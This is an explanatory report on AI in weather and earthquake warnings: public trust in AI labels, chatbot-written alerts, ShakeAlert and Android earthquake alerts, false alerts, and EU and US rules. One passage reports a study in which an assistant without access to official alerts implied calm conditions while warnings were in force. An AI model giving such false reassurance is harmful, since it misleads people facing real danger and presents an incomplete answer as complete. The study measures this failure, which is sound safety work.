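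However, they don't show that this trust is based on a track record. Someone who asks about tomorrow's rain will soon find out whether the answer was right, which may never happen with a legal question. But people can also become used to a system without learning how accurate it is.

Research from other countries mostly concerns AI in government, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews some of it. In a German experiment from 2020, people considered AI decisions in public administration less legitimate than human ones, but the difference shrank when AI supported officials instead of replacing them. In Thailand, trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. If the same is true of warnings, a trusted weather service could introduce an AI model more easily than a distrusted service could introduce the same model.

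### When only the label changes

Surveys about "AI forecasts" leave people to imagine the forecast, and they may imagine a poor one. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same forecast text and changing only whether it is labeled as AI-generated.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-generated messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the message was or to whether they would share it. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so the result isn't due to people overlooking it. However, the word "expert" in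 the labels may have reassured them.

A German experiment with short texts on nutrition also found no significant effect of an AI label on ratings, as Hedrih reports in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*. But only about 35% of those who read a labelled text both noticed that it named a source and correctly identified the source as AI. If the label had lowered trust by half a point on the seven-point scale, but only among those readers, the group's average would have fallen by less than 0.2 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a small note has little effect than that people don't mind AI authorship.

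Other experiments did find an effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels on an article about a policy proposal lowered its perceived accuracy but had little wider effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were sceptical of headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because readers assumed that AI had written them entirely.

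The penalty for using AI is clearest for personal messages. Samoa News' *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI* describes experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read messages such as an emailed apology. Participants who knew that AI had written the message thought the sender lazy and insincere. Those who had no information about who wrote it judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had. However, an apology is supposed to show effort and regret, which a flood alert doesn't need to do.

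In a University of Michigan study, people doubted the authenticity of friendly AI messages but considered hostile ones as authentic as a person's, according to WEMU's *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (2026). Andras Molnar, one of the researchers, suggests that people who receive something negative focus on what is wrong instead of on the writer's intentions. Readers of a warning may do the same, but the study tested whether people thought a feeling was genuine, not whether they would believe that a river is rising.

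None of these experiments used a hazard warning. The forecasters described earlier, who tested a weather product under different names, thought no less of it when researchers called it AI, but they were professionals examining it at length. On the present evidence, an AI label would probably make some readers doubt a warning's accuracy, but it is not known whether the label would lead anyone to stay home during a flood.

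### Chatbots as writers of alerts

Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that emergency managers tend to use jargon in the alerts they write and leave out information that the public needs. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example from a simulated ammonia leak from a derailed train. The alert orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", which means that people near the leak should stay indoors. Residents who don't know the abbreviations would have to work out what to do during the leak.

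A chatbot could rewrite that order in plain language within seconds, but an agency can also get clearer alerts without one. *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025) describes an online tool that a University at Albany team built for FEMA, the US federal emergency agency. Its prompts lead the writer to include the content that research has found best reduces people's delay before they act.

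The Met Office, whose meteorologists draft nearly 300 text products, is testing AI on more routine writing. Bell's *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* describes experiments in which AI turns weather data into text such as the Shipping Forecast for mariners.

Local officials may not wait for such tests. Bittle writes that most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that most experts think its use is already widespread. In October 2026, around the time Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a "sting jet" (a narrow stream of very strong wind) might threaten the coast. He published the graphic, but it was inaccurate. Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who heard about it from a meteorologist, told Bittle that the manager was trying to get people to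 focus on the risk in his county. He either didn't check the graphic against a meteorologist's forecast or didn't notice the mistake.

Residents can also ask a chatbot whether they are in danger instead of checking official alerts. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested what happens when the chatbot has no access to those alerts. He used real US National Weather Service alerts to build 69 cases in which a warning or other alert was active, and counted how often a Claude-based assistant implied that conditions were calm.

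| What the assistant had | False reassurance |
|---|---|
| Official alerts and the instructions written for the finished product | 0 of 66 |
| Official alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 |
| No alerts and neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) |
| No alerts and an instruction to disclose this gap | 31 of 69 (45%) |

The assistant gave the false impression that there was no alert by describing calm conditions, which a user could easily take as a complete answer, though it never explicitly denied that there was one. Telling it to disclose what it couldn't see didn't reduce the problem, and the small increase in the last row could be due to chance.

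Access to the alerts solved this problem, but the assistant could still raise false alarms. In 32 cases without an alert, it raised some alarm 87.5% of the time with neutral instructions and never with the product's own instructions. An agency that tested only whether the chatbot passed on real warnings would have approved the version with neutral instructions despite these false alarms. Only one person classified the answers, and although none of the 66 cases tested for false reassurance showed any, the true rate could still be as high as 5.5%.

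### Errors in the wording

In Fadurudeen's test, the Weather Service had already issued the alerts, so a better weather model would not have helped. The chatbot either lacked access to the correct information or conveyed it badly. The Montana office's AI-made map in January 2026 showed nonexistent towns, which was also a fault of presentation.

Such errors can do as much harm as a bad forecast. In 2017, years before chatbots became common, an inaccurate map on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation during a California flood, according to a government study described in Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*.

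When a chatbot turns a forecast into a warning, an agency can catch copying errors early. Suppose a model predicts that a river will reach 4.2 metres at Northbridge by 6 p.m. Nobody can be sure before the evening whether the prediction is right, but if the chatbot writes "Southbridge" or "6 a.m.", anyone who compares the message with the forecast can see the mistake immediately. Software could compare the place, time, river level and recommended action automatically, and a person could check the rest.

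Translation makes the comparison harder, because the forecaster may not read the language. In the United States, a tornado "watch" means that tornadoes are possible, while a "warning" means that one is imminent or already occurring. If translation software uses the same word for both, readers may not know whether to prepare or take shelter, even if the text is fluent. A bilingual reviewer would notice the error but might need several minutes, which is acceptable for a flood expected tomorrow but too long for a tornado. For hazards that develop quickly, an agency could have reviewers approve standard sentences before the season and let software fill in only the place and time.

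People who need translations may also differ in how much they trust AI and the authorities. Lucy Atkinson's team in Austin, Texas, surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about weather emergencies, trust in government and AI-generated messages, and then compared their engagement with human-written and AI-written content. The team had difficulty recruiting participants, and Atkinson told Texas Connect (2025) that trust in AI varies across populations. A citywide average could therefore hide a community in which few people would act on an AI-written alert.

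There is little evidence on whether the public distinguishes a wrong forecast from a badly written one. The tornado interviews described earlier suggest that many people define false alarms differently from meteorologists, since some counted siren tests and malfunctions. A family that leaves home unnecessarily loses a night's sleep whether the forecast or the map was wrong, and may see no reason to tell the two apart.

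The public can spot wording errors more easily than forecasting errors. Idaho residents can see that a town on a forecast map doesn't exist, even though few of them can tell whether the wind forecast is sound. If they judge the forecast by the map, a harmless spelling mistake could reduce their trust in an agency more than a serious forecasting error that nobody noticed. Experiments could test this by describing the same needless evacuation to all participants, then telling some that the forecast was wrong and others that the message named the wrong town.

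### Should an agency disclose its use of AI?

Evidence from journalism suggests that disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, a nonprofit that trains journalists, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The organisation then helped ten newsrooms add disclosures to real stories. According to WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), 42% of readers said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, 30% said more likely and 28% said neither. The disclosures already explained what AI had done and that a person had been involved, but Lynn Walsh of Trusting News found that distrust decreased as disclosures became more specific about how and why journalists had used AI.

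Vague labels can lower trust even in work made without AI. The foundation of a trade association for US political consultants tested two versions of a campaign advert, one with an AI-generated voice and face and one with no AI content. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that a notice reading "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" reduced approval of the message even on the version made without AI. Political consultants have an interest in showing that such notices are harmful, and "manipulated" would make most viewers suspicious. But the result agrees with Altay and Gilardi's finding that people who read a label assume AI was more involved than it was.

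Deciding when to label a forecast as AI-made is a practical problem for weather services. The Met Office has long used machine learning in its forecasting, although purely AI models aren't yet used in its operational forecasts. If it put "made with AI" on every forecast that involved any machine learning, the label would be true, but it would probably mislead many people into thinking that no physics or forecaster was involved.

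A drop in trust is sometimes justified. If an agency publishes unchecked chatbot translations, residents who learn this have good reason to trust the messages less and look for confirmation. Disclosure does harm if it makes people equally wary of a translation that a bilingual forecaster has checked. Disclosures should therefore help people tell these cases apart. "Software translated this warning, and a forecaster checked the places and times" does this better than "AI-generated".

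Walsh and her colleague Benjamin Toff say that journalists should disclose their use of AI even though disclosure lowers trust. The argument is at least as strong for a public agency. The experiments with personal messages found that people who don't know who wrote a message tend to assume a person did, so if an agency doesn't disclose its use of AI, people may rely on a human check that never took place. The agency also risks having someone else reveal its use of AI after a mistake, when people are least likely to accept an explanation.

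The objection to disclosing the use of AI is that losing trust does more harm in an emergency than in a newspaper. If a line about AI in a flood alert reduced the share of people who leave from 90% to 86%, 400 more people would stay behind in a district of 10,000. Nobody has measured this effect, and it may be zero, but agencies should test for it before a flood.

An agency can avoid most of the risk of disclosing its use of AI by doing so outside the alert, unless the law requires a label on the message itself. An alert has room for little more than the danger, the place, the time and what to do. Before the hazard season, the agency can explain on its website which steps AI performs, who checks them and how often they have gone wrong. Residents can then form an opinion of the system while they have time to ask questions, and journalists and researchers can check the agency's account against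 its record.

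## Alerts sent with no forecaster in between

A hurricane forecaster may have hours to question a model's output, but an earthquake alert is useful only if it arrives within seconds. That leaves no time for anyone to check the alert first, so people can correct it only after it has gone out.

### From the first waves to the phone

Nobody can predict earthquakes, but an early warning system can detect one that has already begun and warn people before the shaking reaches them. This is possible because phone and internet signals travel faster than waves in the ground. The fastest of these waves, called P-waves, usually do little damage, and the slower S-waves bring the stronger shaking.

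In California, Oregon and Washington, the US Geological Survey (USGS) and its partners run a system called ShakeAlert, which uses about 1,400 seismic stations. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Once at least four stations have detected P-waves, an algorithm called EPIC estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Two other algorithms track the earthquake as it grows, one using the strongest shaking so far and the other using satellite measurements of how far the ground has moved. Formulas then use the location and magnitude to estimate the shaking at each distance. If the results exceed set thresholds, ShakeAlert issues a message, which other organisations pass on to phones or use to slow trains. Where stations are dense, the first message usually goes out four to six seconds after the earthquake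 begins.

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system detects earthquakes with phones instead of seismic stations. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) explain that a phone takes part when it is plugged in and lying still. If its motion sensor registers a sudden change, the phone sends the measurements and its approximate location to Google's servers. The servers look for an earthquake that would explain the pattern across many phones, and declare one when confidence is high enough. They then estimate the magnitude and shaking and send the alerts.

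Much of this automation is not AI. Engineers chose ShakeAlert's four-station minimum and its thresholds. Seismologists fitted the shaking formulas to recordings of past earthquakes, so in a sense they are learned from data, but anyone can read them. Either a fixed formula or a trained network could detect a sudden change in a phone's motion. The choice makes little difference to the person holding the phone, since nobody reviews the alert either way.

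### Why waiting helps, and what it costs

A large earthquake grows as the break spreads along the fault, so after five seconds an earthquake that will end at magnitude 6 may look much like one that will reach 7.8. Waiting brings in data from more sensors and also gives the earthquake time to get closer to its final size.

If S-waves travel at 3.5 km per second, strong shaking reaches a town 70 km from the earthquake after 20 seconds. An alert that goes out after 5 seconds and takes 2 seconds to deliver gives the town 13 seconds of warning. If the system waits another 5 seconds for a better estimate, the town gets 8 seconds. McGuire and colleagues expect people to need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, so the delay would leave some of them too little time. The places that shake hardest often get the least warning, because they tend to be closest to the earthquake. In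 a village 21 km away, the shaking arrives after 6 seconds, before either alert.

ShakeAlert deals with this by alerting nobody more than 100 km from the earthquake for the first five seconds after its first message. People that far away can usually wait, because in the example above the S-waves would take almost 29 seconds to travel 100 km. When an earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first magnitude estimate was 6.4, and five seconds later it had fallen to 5.5. According to McGuire and colleagues, the delay kept a needless emergency alert from going to Sacramento.

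The early overestimates result partly from a deliberate choice. In 2019, an older version of ShakeAlert was too slow to determine the size of a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California. Only 25–30% of the measured locations with strong shaking could have received a usable warning, and none of those with very strong shaking could. Engineers then changed EPIC so that its estimates rise faster, and added the pause to limit the false alarms this change causes far from the earthquake.

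Google faces the same trade-off. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the typical error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 0.50 means the estimated ground motion is about 3.2 times too large or too small, and an error of 0.25 about 1.8 times.

### Different thresholds for different actions

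The cost-loss rule sets a lower threshold for actions that lose little time or output. Crouching under a table takes a few seconds, while stopping a production line may lose a day's output. Thresholds for phones also depend on how much an alert disturbs people. The phone thresholds below use the Modified Mercalli scale, which measures shaking at a particular place. On this scale, 3 is weak, 5 is moderate and 8 is severe.

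| Alert | Lowest magnitude | Lowest expected shaking |
|---|---|---|
| US Wireless Emergency Alert | 5.0 | 4 |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | 3 |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | 3 |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | 5 |

A "Be Aware" alert is an ordinary notification, so it makes no sound on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. A "Take Action" alert fills the screen and makes a loud noise whatever the phone's settings.

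Earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 rarely cause damage. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain that the USGS set the alert threshold that low in case the system underestimates an earthquake. McGuire and colleagues find that the USGS could raise it to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes. That would spare people many alerts for harmless shaking.

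### How often the systems are right

Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert detected 95 events that it estimated at magnitude 4.5 or above, and 94 were real earthquakes. Lux and colleagues also report that it mislocated several of them and missed four others, all at the edge of its network. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes over the same period. The 12 include five whose magnitude the system underestimated.

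Google's system had issued 1,279 alerts by March 2024, of which three were false, according to Live Science. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. Both systems therefore have a very low false alarm ratio, but that ratio does not measure whether the right people received an alert in time.

For the April 2025 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, Google's researchers give the system's "Be Aware" alerts a success rate of 90%. That figure counts everyone living where at least weak shaking occurred, whether or not they had a suitable phone. About 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking, for which Google intends the "Take Action" alert. Only about 117,000 of them were in the area that received this alert, and it reached them 7 to 18 seconds after the moderate shaking began.

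The magnitude estimate had peaked at 6.04, below the true 6.2, so the area for the stronger alert was too small. Most of these 8 million people had already received the weaker "Be Aware" alert, and the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues concede that at night the weaker alert would have woken few people.

Alerts can also reach people late or not at all. Google found that most alerts reached phones within 0.1 seconds, but it measured this on about 66,000 phones that had also helped detect the earthquake and so had a working connection. In *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, Saunders and Wald (2025) used reports from the public to study ShakeAlert and found more late and missing alerts than the times of its messages would suggest. They concluded that delivery delays are substantial and vary widely.

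### Turkey: too few alerts

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. That earthquake and a second large one later that day killed more than 55,000 people. Google's alert system was running, but it estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9.

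The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system sent 469 "Take Action" alerts, but ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. Another half a million people received a "Be Aware" alert, which would not have sounded on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. The magnitude estimate was high enough to trigger an alert but much too low for the system to predict dangerous shaking over a wide area, so the low magnitude threshold did not help.

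Google's researchers attributed the failure to limitations in the detection algorithms. Phones can detect such an earthquake in time to warn people. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, a study of the same earthquake, found that the Earthquake Network app, which people have to install, could give up to 58 seconds' notice of strong shaking.

No correction could help once the shaking had arrived. Google later changed the algorithm and replayed the earthquake, and the system generated 10 million "Take Action" alerts. Two geophysicists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* note that the new algorithm can estimate a magnitude of 7.4 within 24 seconds. But the engineers already knew what they had missed when they changed the algorithm, so the replay shows that they fixed this failure but doesn't show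 that the system will work well in the next large earthquake. A milder form of the same problem occurred in the Marmara earthquake, two years after the first.

Google did not admit the failure until July 2025. In 2023 it had told the BBC that the system "performed well", although BBC reporters had spent months looking for people who received the stronger alert before the shaking and found none. For those two years, a government that wanted to know whether it could depend on the system had only Google's favourable account and the BBC's interviews to go on.

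### Brazil: an earthquake only the phones detected

At about 2 a.m. on 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of an offshore earthquake of up to magnitude 5.5. No earthquake had occurred. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that neither Brazilian nor international stations had recorded anything, although they would easily have detected an earthquake of that size.

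Google said that its system had detected phone signals near the coast of São Paulo, according to 9to5Google. That explains what triggered the alert but not what made the phones vibrate. The company switched off its earthquake alerts throughout Brazil while it investigated. Bonggolto notes in *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure* that the company had not revealed the exact cause.

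False alerts stand out more in Brazil because earthquakes are rare there. Between June 2021 and September 2025, Google issued alerts for 203 events in Turkey, or nearly 50 a year. If thunderstorms and other vibrations caused one false alert per decade in each country, about one alert in 480 would be false in Turkey. In Brazil, half would be false if one real earthquake a decade called for an alert. A system could require more evidence where earthquakes are rare, but it would then be slower to warn of a real one.

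### Nevada: five stations and no earthquake

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert falsely announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Alerts went to people hundreds of kilometres away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area. KQED quotes Robert de Groot, ShakeAlert's operations lead, calling it the first "through and through false alert delivery".

ShakeAlert requires readings from four stations so that one passing lorry can't set off an alert. For this false alert, it had readings from five. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a town.

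The four-station rule gives much less protection against false alerts if stations can fail together. Suppose each station gives a false reading in one minute out of 1,000. If the faults are independent, all four stations will give false readings together in one minute out of a trillion. But if three of them share a line that fails in one minute out of 1,000, that line and the fourth station will fail together in one minute out of a million, which is a million times as often. Engineers could count stations on the same line as one, or require agreement from a different kind of sensor. Seismometer readings could have contradicted the phone data in Brazil, and data from motionless phones around Carson City could have contradicted the seismometer readings there. Mousavi and colleagues recommend exploring such combinations, though waiting for a second network would use up some of the warning time.

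FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports that USGS staff, who are on watch around the clock, examined the data after the alert went out and then removed the event. The USGS also announced the cancellation on X (2 News Nevada, 2025). A post or a deleted web page reaches only people who look for it. Someone still sheltering under a desk, or an emergency manager about to send out crews, needs the cancellation on the same phone that received the alert.

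The USGS published its preliminary findings 40 days after the false alert and admitted that its safeguards had been "insufficient". The findings are much more useful to other operators than Google's statement on Brazil, because operators can use them to check whether their own stations share a line.

#### What replays can test

Before a new version of ShakeAlert goes live, engineers replay recordings of past earthquakes through it, including large ones from Japan. They measure how many places with strong shaking would get at least ten seconds' warning, and how many alerts would go to places that then shake noticeably. Software that alerts everyone would score poorly on the second measure. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, made such replays more realistic by running the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey through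 EPIC and including the delays in delivering alerts to phones.

But recordings of earthquakes don't show how the software behaves when there is no earthquake. To catch a fault like the one in Nevada, engineers would also have to replay quiet days, thunderstorms and broken data links, and cut or corrupt the data from several stations at once.

### What these alerts do to trust

After the Marmara earthquake, 67,056 people answered a survey attached to Google's alert. About half said the alert had come before the shaking, 27% during it and 23% after it. People who had received the alert after the shaking were more likely to say they would trust the system less. All the respondents had the same system and could see equally little of how it worked, so opacity can't explain why only some lost trust. The timing of the alert explains part of the difference, which fits the view that people judge a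 warning system by its record. The respondents chose to answer, though, so they may not be typical.

People who had felt no shaking were also more likely to say they would trust the system less. Stogaitis reports that in a survey covering many earthquakes, 79% of people who had received an alert but felt nothing still found it very helpful. The two findings are compatible, because someone may find an alert helpful and still trust the next one a little less. The surveys covered real earthquakes, so they don't show how people react to an alert for an earthquake that never happened, as in Brazil and Nevada.

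The Marmara survey also can't show whether the 2023 failure reduced trust in Google in Turkey. Google admitted the failure three months after the earthquake, so most respondents had probably never heard of it. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin six days after the Nevada alert describes confusion among emergency managers and the public, but that doesn't establish lasting distrust.

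Videos of successful alerts are weaker evidence still. After two strong earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, people posted hundreds of videos of phones sounding before the shaking began. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the alerts at Google, calls them some of the most robust evidence that the system worked as expected. The videos prove that some people were warned in time, but people who got no alert had nothing to film, so the videos can't show how many people the system missed.

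### Floods leave time to check

River floods usually take hours or days to develop, so there is usually time for a forecaster to review an alert before it is sent. The main argument for skipping review is scale, since Google's flood service covers many countries and few of them could have a forecaster watch every river. Software could send clear cases automatically and hold doubtful ones for a person to review, such as when the forecast has jumped since the last run or conflicts with a nearby gauge.

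Forecasts for a river without a gauge are the hardest to check, because there is no record to compare them with. Developers can simulate this case by hiding the records of rivers that do have gauges. If they have records from 1,000 rivers, for example, they can train the model on 900, forecast the other 100, and compare those forecasts with the hidden records. After ten rounds, each hiding a different 100 rivers, they have a forecast for every river from a model that never trained on it.

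The test is too easy if the hidden gauge has a close neighbour in the training data, since two gauges on one river record much the same floods. Developers should hide whole river basins and test on years that the model has not trained on. Even then, rivers with gauges may differ from those without. An average can also mask poor results in some regions. If the model catches 85% of floods on 900 rivers but only 35% on 100 rivers in dry regions, and floods are equally common on all of them, its overall hit rate is still 80%, although a dry country would need to know the 35% figure.

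When alerts go out on an ungauged river, someone has to check whether the floods came. Satellite images can show some floods, and residents can report others. Google collects similar reports for earthquakes by asking people who search for information about one whether they felt it. After the Marmara earthquake, almost 240,000 people answered within five hours.

### When the company and the agency disagree

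On the US West Coast, Android phones deliver ShakeAlert's own alerts, so Google and the USGS can't contradict each other there. Google had no such arrangement in Brazil, where the National Observatory could only deny afterwards that an earthquake had occurred. Galderic Lastras, a geologist at the University of Barcelona, points out in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain that in such cases a private company, not civil protection, decides whether to warn the public.

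Conflicting messages about a flood can remain in place for a day. Suppose Google's alert forecasts flooding tomorrow, but the national agency has issued no warning. The agency may know that an upstream dam will hold back the water, or it may not have looked at that river yet, and residents can't tell which. The agency could help them by saying that it has seen the alert and explaining why it agrees or disagrees.

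A record of past disagreements would also help. If the company has warned 50 times when the agency did not, and floods followed four of those warnings, the chance of a flood is about 8%. Under the cost-loss rule, that would justify carrying valuables upstairs if doing so costs 5% of what a flood would destroy, but not an evacuation that costs 20%.

The opposite case, in which the agency warns of a flood and the company's app shows nothing, is more dangerous because a resident may take the blank map as reassurance. The app should therefore display any official warning in force, whatever its own model predicts. The company and the agency can agree on this before the flood season, along with who may cancel an alert and whom each should phone at the other. Liability for a wrong alert is a separate legal question.

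Google describes its earthquake alerts as a supplement to national systems. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, told the BBC that he worries some places might decide they don't need a system of their own because Google has one. The same could happen with floods. A government that stopped paying for river gauges because Google's flood alerts were free would also lose the measurements it needs to check those alerts.

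## What is required of a warning system, and who answers for errors

The European Union's AI law is detailed and binding, but its strictest rules probably do not cover most hazard-warning models. Much of the other official material on AI warnings is advice, which an agency can ignore without breaking the law, although a court may later ask why it did so.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Two entries on that list might apply to hazard warnings. One covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as roads and water supplies. The other covers systems that assess emergency calls or decide where to send police, firefighters and ambulances, and in what order.

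According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on the purpose its developer intends. A system that forecasts disasters falls under the emergency entry only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. The infrastructure entry applies only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. The table shows how the Commission would classify some examples, two of which come from its *Critical Infrastructure*.

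| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts floods or the spread of wildfires for general use | No | No link to sending emergency services |
| Interprets flood or fire risk so that a commander can position crews in advance | Exempt | Preparatory work that people evaluate and confirm |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | Yes | Shapes the dispatch decision |
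| Predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | Safety component of the water supply |
| Warns electricity grid operators of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several |

On this reading, the AI models that weather services use for guidance are not high-risk. Google's flood and earthquake alerts probably aren't either, although nobody checks them before they go out. They go straight to residents and don't dispatch anyone, and the Commission's examples for emergency services don't include alerts of that kind. A tool that recommends where a fire chief should send crews is high-risk, even though the chief makes the decision.

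In the grid example, the Commission considers only false alarms. It points out that wrongly predicting an outage doesn't cause one. But failing to predict an outage could do harm if the operators had come to rely on the tool and stopped looking for trouble themselves.

A developer can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If a flood model and a program that recommends where to send rescue boats work as one system, the Commission would assess them together. A general weather forecast that the program uses as input would probably not count as part of that system, because it serves many other purposes and runs independently.

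The interpretation of the EU AI Act is not settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, the date of Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

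Even specialists have been inconsistent about what the Act covers. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a report by European science academies for the Commission, notes that the high-risk list omits general early warning. But it also concludes that the provider of its example system, which is for flood warning and damage assessment in Germany, must meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission's later draft supports that conclusion only if the system also directs emergency crews.

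### What a high-risk system would have to do

The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and put the system through a formal assessment before selling it. Three further duties are the most relevant to warnings.

The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy, so a developer could report a good average that hides poor results on the worst floods. The system must also be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly, though they need not be able to follow the model's inner workings. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.

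Technical standards could turn these general duties into specific tests. A developer that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Legal 500 explains that systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

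Since 2 August 2026, another part of the Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated a text that informs the public about a matter of public interest, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. A chatbot's evacuation message seems to fit that description. Disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so the rule mainly affects messages that nobody checked. Breaking the rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

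Older EU law covers how warnings are delivered. Since June 2022, member states with a public warning system have had to get its alerts to the phones of people in the affected area. The rule applies however the forecast was produced, and it sets no standard for the forecast's quality.

### Rules for US agencies

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who run them and provide human oversight.

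The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of dams and emergency services. The list doesn't name weather forecasting, so whether forecasting counts as high-impact depends on what "principal basis" means. NOAA could argue that its AI ensemble doesn't qualify because forecasters weigh it against other guidance. That argument weakens when forecasters follow a model more closely, as National Hurricane Center forecasters did with DeepMind's model during Hurricane Isaias. If an AI system sent public alerts by itself, it would be hard to deny that its output was the principal basis for them.

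Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, so outsiders can check how NOAA has classified a system and dispute the classification. The memorandum binds agencies but not companies, so it doesn't apply to alerts that Google sends on its own behalf.

### International advice

The World Meteorological Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are United Nations agencies that exert influence mainly through technical cooperation. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025) offers information to disaster agencies but sets no mandatory requirements. It recommends involving everyone from local communities to emergency managers in designing and evaluating warning systems. None of its case studies shows AI helping to deliver warnings or tell people how to respond, although those steps failed in Libya in 2023.

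ITU has also adopted the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for alerts. The format has separate fields for how urgent, severe and certain a hazard is, and a message type that cancels an earlier alert. After a false alarm like the one in Nevada, an agency could use this message type to cancel the alert through the same channels, provided the phone services pass the cancellation on. Countries can adopt the format without a law requiring it.

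The WMO secretariat reports in *Forecasting the Future* that companies, academics and weather services agreed on the need to invest in "people, principles and partnerships" if AI is to enter daily forecasting. An agency couldn't use that aim to decide whether a particular model is fit for issuing warnings.

### Would the proposed rules have exposed known failures?

In *From speed to trust*, Wang and Qin (2026) argue that extreme-weather forecasts need more than accuracy. They propose common labels for forecasts, "impact-ready" model cards and regulatory sandboxes for extreme events. A model card is a short, standard document describing a model's training data, test results and known weaknesses. A sandbox is a controlled trial under a regulator's supervision.

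A good model card would have exposed some of the failures described earlier. When researchers removed the strongest cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, its everyday scores did not show the gap. A card listing the strongest storm in the training data for each ocean would have shown it. A card would not have prevented Google's underestimate of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, because it can't list a weakness that nobody has found. However, a duty to update the card could have revealed the failure before Google admitted it in 2025.

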